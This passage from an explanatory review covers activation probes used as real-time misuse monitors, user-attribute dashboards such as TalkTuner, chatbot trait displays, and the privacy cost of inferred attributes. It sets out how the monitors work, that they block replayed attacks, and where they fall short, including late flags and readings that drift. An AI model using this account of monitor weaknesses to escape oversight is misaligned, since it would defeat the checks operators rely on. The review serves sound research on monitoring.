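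On these tests, the main advantage of probes was that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. They were about as accurate as Flash reading the text, so the results give little reason to think that the activations revealed anything the text didn't.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, report a larger gain in accuracy. At Reflection AI, they built a probe for the company's 501-billion-parameter model, Beam. The probe is a small recurrent network that updates a running state at every token, so it can combine evidence from different messages. They trained it on over a million labelled chunks of conversations in which a model uses tools. Labelling each chunk, rather than each whole conversation, lets the probe learn to score a harmful request differently from the refusal that follows it.

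The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless conversations in a validation set. A monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7% from the text. The probe was also trained on a million examples of what counts as harmful, so the difference doesn't show how much the activations contributed. A text classifier trained on the same chunks would be a fairer comparison.

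The researchers also replayed attacks against Beam that had succeeded 8.27% of the time. If every attack that the probe flagged by the end of the reply is counted as blocked, the estimated success rate falls to 0.56%. The practical benefit depends on how early the probe flags an attack, because a flag at the end of a reply is too late if the user has already read the reply. Running the probe on an extra graphics processor reduced the model's output speed by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

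The software that runs models processes pieces of many conversations together, so a monitor must assign each activation to the right user and token. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes a tool for this that lets operators run a probe either inline, where it can stop the reply, or alongside the model, where it can only observe. Operators have to supply their own probes.

### Displays for users

A probe's readings can also be shown to the user. The researchers who trained the 2024 probes for user attributes on Llama-2-Chat built them into a dashboard called TalkTuner, which displayed the attributes the model appeared to assign to the user beside the chat and updated them as the conversation went on. Users could also set an attribute themselves, such as changing gender to male, and the software then steered the model accordingly and generated a new answer.

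Nineteen people tried an ordinary chat, a chat with the dashboard, and a chat with the dashboard and its controls. They asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. On average, participants rated their desire to see the readings 6.1 out of 7, and nearly half identified biased answers. One participant asked for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives, then set socioeconomic status to low, and the model shortened the trip to eight days.

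After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. That is less impressive given that all 19 participants had degrees and at least 17 were between 18 and 34. If the dashboard put all degree holders in one group, always guessing an adult woman with a degree would have been right at least 82% of the time. Averaged over all turns, the readings were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

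A reading that is wrong about the user could still help explain an answer, because matching what the model infers matters more for that purpose than being true. One man who hadn't stated his gender kept getting suggestions of dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model was treating him as a woman. But the users' wording could account for nearly all of these probes' accuracy in their original tests, so such a display may present a guess based on vocabulary as the model's view of a person.

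Later displays show the chatbot's character instead of the user's. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), 80 people designed chatbots by writing system prompts. Some saw a diagram of how strongly their prompt activated traits such as empathy and sycophancy. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. The diagram increased their trust but didn't change how they revised their designs. That extra trust is a doubtful benefit, particularly if the readings could be wrong.

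The same team's second study, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), followed six traits through a conversation with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each trait's direction is the difference of means between replies that express the trait and replies that express its opposite. With v for that direction and a for the activation at the last token of the user's message, the score is

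s = (a · v) / (v · v)

If v is (2, 0) and a is (3, 4), then s is 6/4, or 1.5. The interface can show the score before the reply begins.

The 246 participants predicted a chatbot's behaviour from its system prompt, talked to it, and then rated what they had seen. Each participant had no display, a fixed display, or one that updated at every turn. Displays reduced errors in prediction and rating by 0.36 standard deviations compared with no display, and the updating display reduced them by a further 0.32 compared with the fixed one. If the errors follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 means about 64% of people with a display do better than the average person without one. An earlier abstract of the study, *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency* (2026), reports that people without a display became more confident but not more accurate.

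Karny and colleagues checked the scores against system prompts written to express each trait at levels from 1 to 10. The scores tracked those levels closely, with an R² of at least 0.90. But the wording of a prompt for extreme empathy presumably makes the trait obvious, and the check doesn't show that a direction still represents the same trait late in a conversation. A display meant to show drift in the chatbot's behaviour could itself drift, as the factuality probe did, and give a normal reading when the user most needs a warning.

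### The privacy cost

Displaying the attributes a model has inferred about a user reveals inferences that would otherwise stay hidden, but also puts them in a form that a company can store or sell. Seven of the 19 participants in the dashboard study worried about privacy, and some mentioned targeted advertising. Others said they would rather see the model's inferences about them than have them hidden.

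The risk would remain without the probes, because much of the information is in the text. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users explicitly described themselves, then had Llama-3.3-70B infer each person's country, gender and age group from the rest. Its F1 scores, weighted by group size, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Most of the signal for country and gender was present in the first 5% of a person's history.

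These scores look much better than those of probes on single conversations, but the two aren't directly comparable. The model had long histories, and the scores are weighted by group size, which hides failures on small groups. The model mistook half of the women for men and didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. It also got the nationality of about half of the Pakistani users wrong, often labeling them American or British. The researchers traced the errors to stereotypes, such as associating technical subjects with men and fluent English with Americans.

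Storing such inferences can therefore harm people. A correct inference exposes something the user chose not to reveal, and an incorrect one may affect the advice or prices the user is offered, without the user knowing why. Probes could make it easier to collect these inferences at scale, since they can produce a reading at every message with very little computation. Misuse monitors can cause the same harm if the operator keeps a record of every false alarm.

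*Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) describes a workshop at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center where participants discussed the dashboard. Some objected that probes can reflect stereotypes more than insight and that a simple display can obscure a complex system. Their proposals included testing probes on real conversations and giving users access to the traits inferred about them.

Access is easier to justify if the software shows the reading only to the user and then deletes it. The operator already has the conversation, so a temporary display adds little to what it could already infer. Correction is more difficult. A user who changes "female" to "male" to stop getting dress suggestions has replaced an uncertain guess with a confirmed fact, and someone who corrects their income may disclose something they never wanted to discuss. An option to clear an attribute, or to stop the model from using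 it, would let people reject a wrong inference without supplying the right answer.
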